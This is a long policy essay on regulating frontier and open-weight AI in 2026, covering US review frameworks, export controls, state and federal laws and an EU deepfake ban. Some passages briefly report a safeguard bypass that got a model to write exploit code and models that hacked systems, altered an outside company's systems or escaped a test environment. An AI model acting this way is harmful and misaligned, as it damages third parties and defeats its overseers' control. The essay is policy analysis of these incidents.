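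Many companies already screen DNA orders, but their practices vary widely. In the United States, a 2024 framework made federal research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen, and a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. Even a strict version of that condition would apply only to buyers with federal funding. Requiring all sellers to screen would cover the other buyers, but the requirement would also have to apply to makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories produce DNA without ordering it.

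## The White House framework that leaves out open-weight models

In 2026, the US government set up a voluntary programme to test the hacking ability of the strongest models before release. People briefed on the programme say it covers only closed models. By contrast, a company that screens DNA orders checks a sequence the same way whichever model designed it.

### From the June order to the August meeting

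President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to prepare a classified set of hacking tests and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, some of whom get it early to help protect critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

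The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, and it applies based on a model's measured ability instead of its training compute. A rule like that could cover GLM-5.3, which is probably below the European compute threshold but hacks very well. It would still miss Evo 2, because the tests cover only hacking.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under the export regulations.

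Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

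Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran those tests itself while trying to get its products back on the market, so they are not neutral evidence.

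The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Access to both models returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

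Lawyers doubt that the export regulations fit such a case. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of a hosted model stay on American servers, and only the use of the model crosses a border. A Harvard Law Review blog essay also calls the regulations "a strained fit". The directive still worked within hours because one company controlled every copy of the model, whereas no government could have withdrawn the open-weight Kimi K2.7 that way.

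### What people briefed on the framework report

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not describe the contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies (Forlini, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The text is unpublished, so the details below come from people briefed on the meetings. They may have misunderstood or left things out, and officials may have changed the framework since.

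Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account. A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a risk to national security, though the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. During a review of up to 30 days, a covered model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and want to see models close to their final form.

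Deleting the word "closed" would not bring in many open-weight models, because the state-of-the-art condition would probably still exclude them. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by months at hacking, so they are seldom state of the art when released. To cover a model like GLM-5.3, the framework would need to apply to models above a fixed level of dangerous ability, even as the frontier advances.

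The review could also shorten the warning that defenders get from frontier models. GLM-5.2 appeared 131 days after the closed model it matched. If the government had held that closed model for 30 days before trusted partners got access, and Z.ai had still finished on the same date, the partners would have had 101 days to prepare. If Z.ai depended on the closed model's outputs, the delay would have slowed Z.ai too, and the partners would have lost less time. The government could use the 30 days for preparations the June order assigns it, such as setting up a clearing house for software flaws and improving access to security tools for rural hospitals and local utilities.

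Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering whether to add open-weight models. No decision to add them has become public since, but outsiders could easily miss a change because the document is secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, since a developer would need the questions to train a model to pass a test, and a description of the procedure would not reveal them.

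### Reasons for leaving open models out

Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American programme has no leverage over their developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the framework was never going to be "the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. American companies cooperate partly to keep good relations with the government, and since June they have known what the government can do to a closed model. But the lack of leverage over Chinese developers doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out open models from American companies such as Meta and Nvidia, which have good reason to want the same good relations.

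The administration also wants American open models to succeed. White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in August 2025 that the country needed to offer the best ones for others to build on, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, against rumoured restrictions on Chinese open models, which many American start-ups use. International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* adds that a mix of open and closed models lets defensive tools spread widely. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in is an example. These are strong reasons not to ban open models, but testing them for a month would not ban them.

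Though some people think review is pointless because nobody can recall published weights, this is a reason to test open models before publication, when the results can still affect the release.

A more modest defence of the exemption is that closed models caused the most alarming incidents of the summer. Mitchell reports Hugging Face's finding that two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Officials with limited staff could reasonably start with the developers of closed models. MacCarthy replies that Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, although it did not enter anyone else's systems.

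### The same ability in two forms

In August Meta intended to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model that had broken into another company. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 would face just because Meta plans to give it away. Version 1.2 needs testing more, because Meta could repair or withdraw version 1.1 but could do neither with version 1.2 after publication.

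A developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights. Few are likely to do so for that reason alone, because a closed model earns its developer far more than a month's delay costs. The more serious problem is that a government can restrict a closed model because of an ability and have no plan for open models with the same ability. If Anthropic's tests were right, this happened in June, when the Commerce Department forced a model off the market for writing a demonstration that anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 could have produced.

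### Proposals for reaching open weights

Several proposals would extend oversight to open-weight models. They differ mainly in whom they would regulate and when, and none would make it possible to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | When it acts | What it cannot reach after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for weights | Developers under US law | Before they share the weights abroad | Published copies, and misuse within the US |
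| Trade restrictions on a named lab | Companies that supply the lab | Before its next model | The models it has already published |
| Duties on hosts and clouds | US download sites and computing providers | For as long as they offer the model | Private machines and foreign hosts |
| Review before publication | US developers, and foreign ones that want the US market | Before the weights go online | Later fine-tuning, and copies published abroad |
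| Antitrust safe harbour | US labs that choose to claim it | At each scheduled release | Other labs' models, and later changes to its own |
| Public money for safer models | Only developers that want the money | On delivery of the model | Anyone who prefers a more dangerous model |

**Export controls.** In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The rule did not cover published weights, according to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer, but not to publish it online for anyone to download. The Commerce Department justified the exemption by saying that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The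 Open Weight Paradox*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

A licence that covered published weights would end open release, because the developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them. Just Security argues that it would also do little about domestic misuse. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, adds that such controls have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods.

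Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that trade controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For example, a lab that is still training a model needs chips, which are physical goods. The Commerce Department has considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would require companies to get a licence before supplying them with American technology. This might delay the successor to Kimi K3, but K3 itself would remain available. According to an essay in Just Security, export controls can gain time but probably cannot determine who leads in AI now that open-weight releases spread progress around the world.

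The administration has also considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Unlike the other proposals, this one could still have an effect after a model's weights are released. Most people download open weights from a site like Hugging Face, and the largest models need expensive chips that users usually rent from cloud companies. MacCarthy argues that a ban on a model that failed its tests could cover both hosting sites and cloud companies, and could drive the model underground, where ordinary businesses would not use it.

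The effect would depend on the size of the model. A cloud company can watch for attacks by customers who run the full GLM-5.3 and cut them off, but it can't monitor someone who runs the smaller Flash version at home. Foreign cloud companies could also take customers that American ones turn away, which is why MacCarthy wants an agreement with China. Making hosts fully liable for any breach would be a clumsy way to improve monitoring, because they can't guarantee how a model will behave in every customer's software and might stop offering open models. Requiring them to monitor the riskiest open models and respond to reports of abuse would do less damage.

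**Review before publication.** MacCarthy would make safety tests a condition of access to the US market for all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic. This would give Washington some influence over Chinese labs, because they sell services as well as giving weights away. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The company's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the model's release. A lab that wanted neither American customers nor American hosts could ignore the rule.

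Users can strip out whatever safeguards reviewers approve, which is the usual objection to reviewing open-weight models. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its refusals removed how to make poliovirus, and it answered, though that doesn't show the answer would work. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can notice abuse and close the account. A better reply is to test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, so a short review need not prevent open release.

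Leading American labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models by distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a trade. Labs that claim the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The labs already want the protection, so they would have a real incentive to accept. The trade would make careful releases more common but would not affect careless ones elsewhere. The schedule also creates a risk. A lab that is late with a promised release will want the evaluators to hurry, so the evaluators' independence would matter more than the details of the timetable.

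*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Federal agencies that need to adapt and host their own models would favor secure American open models when buying, and closed developers could sell other American labs the right to train on their models' outputs.

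The money could pay for safety work that a start-up giving its product away cannot afford. For example, the standard could require developers to filter dangerous biology out of the training data. Subsidies can change which models hospitals and start-ups use by default, but a criminal will choose whichever free model is best for attacks. Hedlin also argues that if the United States proposed safety rules for open models without having strong open models of its own, China could see the rules as an attempt to cripple its industry.

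Reviewing open-weight models before publication would probably do the most to reduce the danger from American models, and placing legal duties on hosts would help with Chinese ones. Both measures should apply only to models that score well on ordinary tests of hacking or biology, since most open models are no more dangerous than software people already have.

### Whether weights are speech

An American rule requiring permission to publish weights could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing harm afterwards. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission under the export rules of the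 time. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both the program's source code and the paper describing it were speech, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

It is unclear how far the Bernstein ruling extends to a model. Programmers can read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. Researchers do study weights and publish what they find, though, and a developer may release a model partly to show other people how it works. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats constitutional protection of code as settled, which goes further than the ruling supports.

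*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. The system would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, and the government would have to prove the danger. The framework described in August would not meet these requirements if officials made it compulsory, because developers don't know exactly what counts as a national security risk. Congress would probably also have to create the licensing power, since the June order disclaims it.

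The other proposals raise fewer constitutional problems. Restrictions on what the government buys are the safest, and Sharma notes that Congress has so far enacted only this kind of limit on Chinese models. One law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful.

### Countries that build on open models

The June directive affected every Anthropic customer outside the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with the Amazon report. In response, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier ability without the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare. A ministry with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the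 American or Chinese government decides.

American restrictions on open models could therefore push other countries towards Chinese ones, which are often the cheapest available. Southeast Asian developers have hedged by building their regional models on both American and Chinese ones. If American companies stopped publishing weights, or could do so only after long delays, these developers would have fewer American models to choose from. Any strict licensing system would have this drawback, though a review of up to 30 days would add little to it.

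A country that has its own copy of an open-weight model can still depend on other countries. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma compares this with telecoms, where China financed cheap Huawei equipment that many countries then found hard to replace. In her view, countries depend on what they need to run the model, such as chips, cloud services and trained engineers, and above all on the next version, which only the developer can supply.

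China could also stop supplying open-weight models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and control, and that Beijing had not yet settled how to balance them. In early September, Sharma cited reports that China was considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. If China imposed them, a country that had built its services on Qwen would keep its copy but fall further behind with each new version it couldn't get.

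## California's revenue line and regulation by developer

Most of the rules described so far select which models to regulate. A regulator can also select which companies to regulate, since a few rich developers train most of the strongest models and can best afford to manage the risks. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, combines the two approaches. Training compute determines which developers the law covers, and revenue determines how much they have to do.

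### California's two lines

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). To count as a foundation model, a system must be trained on broad data, produce general output and suit many kinds of task, so a DNA model like Evo 2 would probably fall outside the definition at any size.

Later training counts towards the compute total if the developer does it. A company that trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a frontier model, though neither stage would reach the compute threshold alone. The act doesn't mention synthetic data or abandoned training runs, so developers near the threshold have some discretion in how they count.

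A company that trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Matter | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| New or substantially modified frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments |
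| Serious safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Safety framework | None required | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use of its models | No duty | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Safety staff who report dangers | No retaliation | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
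| Civil penalty for failing to publish or report | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The risk assessments concern catastrophes, which the act defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The act therefore requires little of smaller frontier developers, and it sets no civil penalty for those that fail to comply.

SB 53 originally covered more. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents. They also dropped foundation models below the compute threshold, along with a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation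 may then be necessary.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. But the act requires it to keep them focused on the frontier and on "well-resourced" developers, so its reviews are more likely to raise the thresholds than to lower them.

### New York adopts California's definitions

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models as well, and set a $100 million minimum computing cost. The March 2026 amendments removed both, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had criticized the first version for putting broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity".

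The final version of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's compute and revenue lines. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days. Large developers must also register every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of the new supervising office's costs. Penalties, which also apply only to large developers, reach $3 million for repeat violations. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but the statute defines who is covered. Academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt.

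### Regulating the company

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against using models as the main trigger for regulation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say a law could count spending on compute instead.

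One of their reasons is that a model's size can be misleading. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1. It was a far smaller model that still beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, and training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A company could also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and such a system would not necessarily be safer than a single large model.

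Other dangers come from how a company behaves. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own tests, and the danger would appear only when somebody connected the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which supervisors watch as a whole because a safe product can quickly become risky if the bank's internal controls fail.

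SB 53 already regulates partly by developer, since it requires a large developer's framework to address internal use, governance and the security of unreleased weights. But the framework has to cover these only for frontier models. Under the Carnegie proposal, a covered company could owe duties for everything it trains, stores or uses.

The proposal also doesn't require a definition of a new model. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new ability it had found, whatever it called the product. That might help in cases like GLM-5.3, where Z.ai more than doubled an ability to build attacks without changing the base model.

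Ball and Ramakrishnan leave much to other law. They don't consider narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces, and they point out that crimes like identity fraud are already illegal. They accept that their trigger may cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and worry that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

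### Z.ai and its $105 million

Z.ai is a difficult case for both approaches. CAISI put the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

On the published figures, SB 53 doesn't cover Z.ai because its model used too little compute. The base model took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, so Z.ai would have had to use more than 13 times as much again in post-training to become a frontier developer. Even if California dropped the compute condition, the heavier duties wouldn't yet apply, because Z.ai's revenue is about a fifth of the amount required. That revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it kept doubling, it would reach $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Because the act looks at the previous year's revenue, Z.ai would then become a large developer in January 2029 without the compute condition,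 two and a half years after it released GLM-5.2. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue line at $100 million, which Z.ai's 2025 revenue exceeded by $5 million.

The Carnegie trigger would almost certainly have missed Z.ai too, since $1 billion is more than nine times the company's 2025 revenue. But Z.ai's stock market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion by mid-July, so it may now be able to raise that much for research and might soon meet the trigger. The valuation also suggests that revenue is a poor measure of a company's means, because a company worth $65 billion can afford a safety team even if its revenue is low.

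Whether a state could make Z.ai obey is a separate question. SB 53 isn't expressly limited to Californian developers and may apply outside the state, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights that New Yorkers can download would plausibly count.

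Enforcement would be much harder. A state attorney general would have to persuade a court that it had authority over a company in Beijing, and then find American assets or income to collect from. A penalty of $1 million would matter little to Z.ai. The threat of losing American customers might work better, but neither act gives the state a general power to block a foreign developer's sales.

An American company with Z.ai's compute, revenue and spending would also be exempt, even though it would be easy to sue. A legislature can fix that by lowering the thresholds. To influence a developer that stays abroad, it needs other tools, such as the duties on hosts and cloud companies discussed earlier.

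### A small modifier and a large company's small model

Suppose a firm with ten employees fine-tunes a downloaded model to attack software. Under both state laws, a frontier developer must itself have used enough compute to meet the 10^26 threshold, so the firm is not covered even if the original was a frontier model. California in effect requires a modifier to use the full 10^26, which no small firm will reach, whereas the European threshold is a third of the original model's compute. The Carnegie trigger would not cover the firm either.

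SB 53 may have more effect through the original developer. It defines deploying a model to include offering it for modification, so a large developer that publishes frontier weights arguably has to consider what other people could turn them into. That would be a reason to run tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. But the requirement would apply only above both the compute and revenue lines, and most of the open-weight models discussed so far are below the compute line.

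The results are different when a large company releases a small model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion active parameters. To reach 10^26 operations, it would need

10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.6 × 10^9) ≈ 4.6 × 10^15 tokens

which is more than 160 times as much text as Z.ai used to pre-train GLM-5. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, but its framework and risk assessments have to cover only its frontier models. One part of SB 53 does reach further. The whistleblower rules protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including small ones. Under the Carnegie proposal, the small model could come under the same supervision as the rest of the company's work.

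| Case | State laws | Carnegie trigger | Could a US state enforce a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Very probably not covered | Probably not covered | With difficulty |
| Small American firm that modifies a model | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, if it can identify the firm |
| Large American developer's small model | Only California's whistleblower rules | Covered | Yes |

The Carnegie proposal improves on the state laws in the third case, which matters because large companies have the staff and data to make small models unusually capable.

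### The federal bills of 2026

Congress spent much of 2026 on bills that would replace some state rules with federal ones. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three proposals most directly affect who is covered.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, with heavier duties for large ones | Blocks laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years |
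| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on their size | Sets national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | AI labs and their frontier models | Overrides some laws on disclosure and incident reporting |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first as a discussion draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft largely follows the state laws but adds the $50 million revenue floor for every frontier developer. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a frontier model without having to make even the basic disclosures that California requires. Z.ai would meet the revenue threshold but not the compute threshold. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that Mythos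 Preview's hacking ability had moved her to support the bill. Yet the draft's definition would leave out Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came close to that ability four months later.

The federal draft's duties depend on a developer's size, but whether it blocks a state law depends on the law's subject. Suppose California acted on its own finding and required developers of models above 10^24 operations to test them for hacking ability during training. The draft would block that law because it regulates development, but would not replace it, because the developers are too small for the federal duties. According to both the Future of Privacy Forum and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could also displace existing state frontier laws, including the one Illinois passed in 2026. State laws on how people distribute or use AI would survive. A duty to test a model before publishing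 its weights involves both development and distribution, so the courts would probably have to decide whether the draft blocks it.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. Its requirements include independent audits and risk-management frameworks. Scott Franklin, its Republican co-sponsor, praised it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the top (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors' summary promises uniform national standards, so a state that wanted stricter rules for smaller developers could face the same obstacle.

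Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that registered evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would examine each lab and its frontier models. BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) says a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model. The test for blocking a model is based on danger instead of the developer's revenue, but a model from outside the covered group might never get the evaluation that would reveal the danger.

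The journalist Shakeel Hashim called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has promised to revise the draft, including the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

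### What size lines do well

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a safety framework, the tests behind it and the reports cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with $5 million would spend 40%, and might sell itself to a larger rival instead. Size thresholds prevent this and match a company's duties to the staff and money it has to carry them out.

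A company's size is also easy to check. The company knows last year's revenue, accountants can verify it, and the list of leading developers changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates, and courts have long dealt with this kind of evasion in banking and labour law. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

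These are good reasons to put the heaviest duties on the largest companies, but they don't show that smaller ones are safe. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost little more than half a percent of the Carnegie trigger. As abilities get cheaper, a developer's finances become a worse guide to whether it has them. The compute line will also distinguish developers less well over time. Maldonado cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. If that happens, California's revenue line will mostly determine which developers face the heaviest duties.

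### Mixed triggers

SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that exceed both the compute line and the revenue line. Each additional requirement exempts more companies. A law that applied to developers exceeding either line would cover more of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a law that would apply to any developer with at least one model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would cover everything that developer does. With only a modest change to existing law, this would cover the large company's small model, but it would not cover Z.ai.

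Research spending is a better trigger than revenue, because AI developers often spend investors' money for years before they earn much from customers. A spending threshold of $100 million instead of $1 billion would probably cover more companies like Z.ai and still exempt most start-ups. However, research spending is harder to verify than revenue, since someone must decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, and even the lower threshold would miss a developer that cheaply modifies someone else's model.

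A capability test measures the danger directly. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on the relevant abilities and update it regularly, and Sexton also favours a capability-based federal definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would reward developers for not testing, because a company that never tests for a dangerous ability never has to report one. This problem is serious if the developer runs the test, but smaller if the government does. The government can test open-weight models without permission, but only after they are released.

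Developers also need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. SB 53 lists this among the aims of a good definition, but a capability test cannot provide that certainty. A law could allow for this uncertainty by keeping the first duties light for small firms.

The most promising combination would cover any developer that spends heavily on research or whose model does well on ordinary tests of programming or biology. The developer's size would determine only how much it has to do. A large company would need a full safety framework for all its models. A small company with a strong model would need a short test for dangerous abilities before release and would have to report serious incidents. CAISI or a similar body could run that test at public expense, so that a ten-person firm would not have to hire its own evaluators.

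## Rules triggered by use, from banned deepfake tools to counting users

A single programmer can run a website that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. This takes neither a frontier model nor $500 million in revenue, so the site would never meet California's conditions or cross the European compute threshold. Lawmakers can cover such sites by restricting the activity itself, whatever model is behind it. For harms that build up slowly across many people, they can also base rules on how many users a model has.

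### Fake sexual images from small models

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual abuse images of children online and gets them removed, has the best figures on one part of this harm. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw.

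Still images have since increased as well. The charity found 6,310 in the first half of 2026 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*), compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

These numbers depend partly on how hard the analysts look. AI material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery they handle, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). But better searching alone does not seem enough to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443.

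Children are also reporting more suspected fakes. British under-18s can ask Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may come from ordinary editing software. By the end of June, the service had acted on 268 reports that involved both confirmed abuse material and suspected faking (ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*).

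People can make such images without a large model. Low-rank adaptation, the fine-tuning method described earlier, lets people with little skill or money adapt an image model to depict a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation puts the minimum at about 20 pictures and 15 minutes. Even on an A100 chip running at its full rated speed, 15 minutes of training would use about 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly one 35-millionth of the European threshold.

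The underlying models can be small too. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from 2022, took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips to train, by its developers' own account. With the weekly figure for that chip given earlier, its training compute was at most

(150,000 ÷ 168) × 1.9 × 10^20 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than a fiftieth of the European threshold, and the true figure is lower because chips seldom reach their rated speed. Newer image models take more compute, but anyone with a copy of an older one can still use it.

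### The European ban of December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act, mostly to simplify it and postpone parts of it. It also adds two bans to the Act's short list of prohibited practices, and both apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

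The ban applies differently to the companies that offer a system and to those that use it:

| Who | What the ban covers | What remains lawful |
|---|---|---|
| A company offering a tool made for such images | Putting the tool on the market | A tool for images of adults that reliably collects their consent |
| A company offering a general image tool | Offering it without adequate safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result | The same tool with adequate safeguards, if the company also corrects misuse it learns of |
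| An organisation using any tool | Using it in order to make such images | Accidental results, and harmless use of a badly protected tool |

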